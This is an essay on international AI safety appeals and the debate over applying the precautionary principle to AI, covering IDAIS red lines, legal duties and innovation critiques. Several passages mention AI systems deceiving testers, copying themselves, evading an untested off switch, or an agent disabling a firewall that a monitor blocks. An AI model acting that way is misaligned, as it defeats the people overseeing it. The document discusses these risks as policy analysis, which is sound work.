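Scientists from China and the West had already put the burden of proof on developers. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far.

IDAIS's second meeting, in Beijing, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), eighteen months before the Global Call. The signatories propose that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also propose that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators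 about whether it might cross the other red lines. This last red line matters because any demonstration of safety is worthless if the model can fool its testers.

The Beijing signatories wanted the "onus" on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. They would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, which are very different standards. A proof, if anyone could produce one, would cover every case within its assumptions, not just the cases someone had tested.

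Six months later, the Venice meeting made the demand more precise. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds for a model's capabilities. Developers would need to do only limited testing unless a model crossed these thresholds, in which case they would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and states could require experts to approve it before further training or release.

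The Venice standard, which came a year before the Statement, is close to the Statement's condition of scientific consensus. It is easier to apply because the thresholds exclude ordinary systems and a specific party decides whether the evidence is good enough.

The Shanghai meeting in 2025 again called for red lines and research on systems that are safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. By the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists were describing some dangers as imminent. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The scientists warn that groups or individuals with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that "some damage is now likely".

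Most of the London measures against cyberattacks are therefore preventive, such as strengthening the defences of hospitals and water systems. The measures on biology are more precautionary. The scientists would limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users until better defences exist. They also want legally binding thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release of models with strong cyber capabilities, above all where a developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterwards. They conclude: "Preparing before capabilities emerge, rather than after, must now be the default posture." This describes precaution, but the word does not appear in the Beijing, Venice or London statements.

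These appeals rest mainly on expert authority. That is a good basis for claims about what models can do, but expertise in computer science does not settle how much danger the public should accept. The London signatories partly recognise this and want public authorities to test early any models with dangerous biological capabilities, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

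### Religious and moral appeals

Religious leaders have mostly joined wider coalitions. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as did the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". These two objections lead to different policies, because proof of safety would answer only the charge of danger. Someone who thinks creating such machines is immoral could accept the Statement only because it also requires public agreement.

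In March 2026, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside trade unions and family-policy groups. Two of its principles are that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible, and that AI used in medicine or law should owe the same duties as a human professional. The first applies only after harm has occurred, so it concerns accountability rather than precaution.

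Nobel laureates and other experts issued a declaration in Rome in July 2026. Its religious connection is most visible in the title used by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), since Pope Leo XIV spoke of an "unarmed and disarming" peace in his first greeting after his election. The Elders, a group of former leaders, published the same declaration under a secular title, *Humanity at the Threshold*.

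The passages on AI in British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration* appeal to humanity's interests, international law and human rights. The declaration closes with a line from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear weapons, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". This is a moral appeal supported by general references to law.

One clause of the declaration is precautionary, though it does not use the word. Under it, no organisation should begin, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them. A laboratory could meet this condition with an off switch that nobody has tested against a system trying to avoid it, because the clause does not require proof that the switch works. The clause also does not cover self-improvement that is only mostly automated.

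Two weeks later, on 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, they warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then advance faster than people can understand it. Their inside knowledge makes the warning hard to dismiss as an outsider's speculation.

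### Bengio's two vocabularies

Bengio has signed most of these texts, none of which names the precautionary principle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a research paper published seven months before the Global Call, does name it and argues that it "must be applied" where a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. The paper cites Bourguignon's study and points to the principle's earlier use in research that makes pathogens more dangerous and in proposals to engineer the climate.

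They want developers to turn away from AI agents, which pursue goals in the world, towards a "Scientist AI", which would only explain and predict. They do not conclude that governments should ban advanced AI. The Scientist AI would combine a world model, which would generate theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer.

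Such a system could also supervise agents that other people still build. Suppose an agent wants to switch off a firewall to finish a job faster. The Scientist AI might estimate a 2 per cent chance that an intruder would get in. If the operator's limit is 0.1 per cent, the system blocks the action. If this worked, it would supply probabilities that are now missing, and many decisions would move from precaution to ordinary prevention, although someone would still have to set the limit.

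The paper is not entirely consistent about uncertainty. It calls the likelihood of catastrophe unknown, then cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put it above 10 per cent. The two claims are compatible only if the surveys measure researchers' opinions rather than the risk itself, which is probably the best way to read them.

In his endorsement on the Global Call's *Red Lines* page, Bengio instead calls red lines "a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable AI risks". In his comment on the Statement on Superintelligence, he wrote that people must "scientifically determine" how to design AI that cannot harm anyone.

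The absence of the word "precaution" from the joint appeals is therefore weak evidence of what any signatory believes. Bengio is clearly willing to use the word, but the joint appeals had to be acceptable to hundreds of people with other views. There is no evidence that he or anyone else proposed including it and was turned down.

Given the uncertainty and the stakes, the chief executive of Concordia AI told the Seoul summit in 2024, "I think we should apply the precautionary principle". He said this implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" on red lines. The Global Call's organisers could have made the same argument sixteen months later.

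### Is there already a legal duty?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the most ambitious legal argument, that precaution is a general principle of international law and already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

They first argue that the principle now covers dangerous technologies in general, citing its spread from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They then argue that the alarm among AI experts satisfies the Rio Declaration's condition of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Finally, they connect precaution to due diligence and the right to life, because human rights courts can hear complaints, whereas it is hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction over precaution itself. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle in a 2009 judgment against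 Romania for failing to assess industrial risks properly.

Druzin and colleagues make a reasonable proposal for how the law should develop, but their argument is weak as a description of current law, and their footnotes contain much of the evidence against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that its reach in general international law was limited to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this reversal lacks sufficient international support.

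They still think developers should carry the burden because, as a judge of the International Court of Justice argued in a 1995 dissent about nuclear tests, the party creating the danger often has most of the information about it. But they also say that governments should not authorise AI products until people "fully" understand the potential adverse effects. Hardly any technology could pass that test. Doctors, for example, used anaesthetics safely for generations without fully understanding how they work.

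Their more modest argument is more useful, for example if a country restricts a foreign AI model and the exporter's government brings a trade complaint. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy need not follow the majority of scientists and may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". A government could use that reasoning to defend an AI restriction while experts still disagree, at least where health is at stake, but an appeal to conscience would not help it much.

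*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), a paper on the ethics of building AI with general intelligence, also uses the principle to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that the risks are manageable. It stresses that this is not "an absolute prohibition". However, the paper confuses two versions of the principle. It gives the "strongest formulation" as the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but that is the weak version from the Rio Declaration, and the burden of proof the paper derives from it belongs to the strong version.

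### The charge that precaution blocks innovation

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, is an early and detailed attack on applying the principle to AI. It was partly a response to the European Parliament, which had resolved in 2017 that AI and robotics research and its commercialisation should follow the principle.

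ITIF proposes an "innovation principle" instead. It argues that most new technologies benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and regulate only where markets, courts and existing laws would not be enough. The report's best evidence is research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people from dying of malnutrition in African countries that were slow to approve them. Such deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can trace any one of them to a regulator's decision.

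Many of the report's other examples have little to do with scientific uncertainty. A taxi industry group wanted New York to ban driverless cars for 50 years to protect jobs, and a San Francisco official opposed delivery robots because pavements should be for people. Those proposals may have been bad, but their merits didn't depend on how much anyone knew about the machines' safety.

ITIF also defines only the strong version of the precautionary principle, so the objections apply to the Statement on Superintelligence but much less to the Rio Declaration's wording.

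The think tank concedes that precaution is right for nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". The disagreement is then about whether advanced AI is more like nuclear power or delivery robots. In 2019 ITIF had no doubt, and quoted an entrepreneur who thought a scientist was as likely to build a murderous AI as to assemble the space station from Lego by accident. That confidence looks misplaced now that, as the London scientists reported, AI can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. ITIF's own exception for catastrophic technologies is a fairly good reason to apply precaution to the most capable models, though not to a program that sorts parcels.

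The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) raises the more technical objection that risk frameworks derived from the principle suited older AI built for analysing large data sets but fit language models badly. The institute recommends rules for specific applications instead. Such rules make sense for a medical chatbot or a hiring tool, but they work less well for a model that might copy itself to other computers, because that danger does not depend on the application.

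The London statement responds to the argument about innovation. Its signatories recall that the Chernobyl disaster devastated the nuclear industry and still counts against modern reactors, which are much safer. A serious AI accident could likewise deprive people of the benefits that ITIF wants to protect.

### Can the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Druzin and colleagues quote the passage and try to answer it.

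The strong version of the precautionary principle can rule out every option. It forbids releasing an AI system that designs new antibiotics, because nobody can prove that the system won't help someone design a pathogen. It also forbids banning the system, because nobody can prove that a ban won't leave patients to die of infections the system would have cured. Leaving the decision to the company carries both risks, so the principle forbids that too. It therefore gives no guidance, and people who think it does are probably looking at only one of the dangers.

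Sunstein has proposed limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophes, which removes much of the difficulty. Under his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", he favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the cheapest effective means, against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Druzin and colleagues reasonably conclude that critics who cite Sunstein against all precautionary regulation of AI have read him selectively.

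Sunstein's support has limits, however. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, he examines "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule seems appropriate under Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities, and he mentions AI as a possible case. But according to the summary in The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty*, maximin causes serious problems when eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, or would give up large benefits or potential "miracles".

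If the worst result of allowing a technology is extinction, maximin favours a ban, whether the lost medicines would have saved a thousand lives a year or ten million, because it compares only the worst outcomes. Supporters of AI expect very large benefits, so this is a problem for anyone who would justify a permanent ban by the worst case alone.

A temporary prohibition is easier to defend. Extinction would end every future benefit, whereas a delay forfeits only the benefits of the years in between. People who die during the delay are still a real loss, though, and the delay could be long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, considers halting development for decades, which would make the lost benefits hard to dismiss as minor. It argues that because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities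 will appear, governments should set conservative limits and not risk overshooting. This is precautionary reasoning, although the proposal does not call it that.

Some of the disagreement is about whether AI development should continue while experts are divided over the risk. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, opposes regulating AI for existential risk because "there is no consensus" that the risk exists. He would postpone rules until regulators know more. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would instead postpone the technology until scientists agree it is safe. More research may eventually settle whether the risk exists, but people will still disagree about what to do in the meantime.

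### Whether the word helps

Omitting the word "precaution" has not protected anyone from the criticism. The Statement does not mention precaution, but the podcast notes in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* describe Tegmark's position as a "precautionary stance".

Some advocates of a prohibition avoid the dispute by arguing from self-interest. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. A government that rejects the precautionary principle could accept this argument if it believed the danger was real.

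The usual objection to a moratorium is that each country would still be tempted to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, but it is weaker when countries stop together. The paper models the choice between racing and a moratorium based on each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty. It finds that a moratorium can sometimes serve a state's own interest, though the room for one currently looks limited.

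The word "precaution" is most useful when a government has to justify a restriction to a court or a trade panel, because the principle comes with case law and tests such as proportionality and review. In a petition it is less useful and is likely to cause an argument about which version the signatories mean. A drafter can prevent most of that argument by stating the version in the same sentence, for example by limiting it to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and by saying who must produce the evidence.
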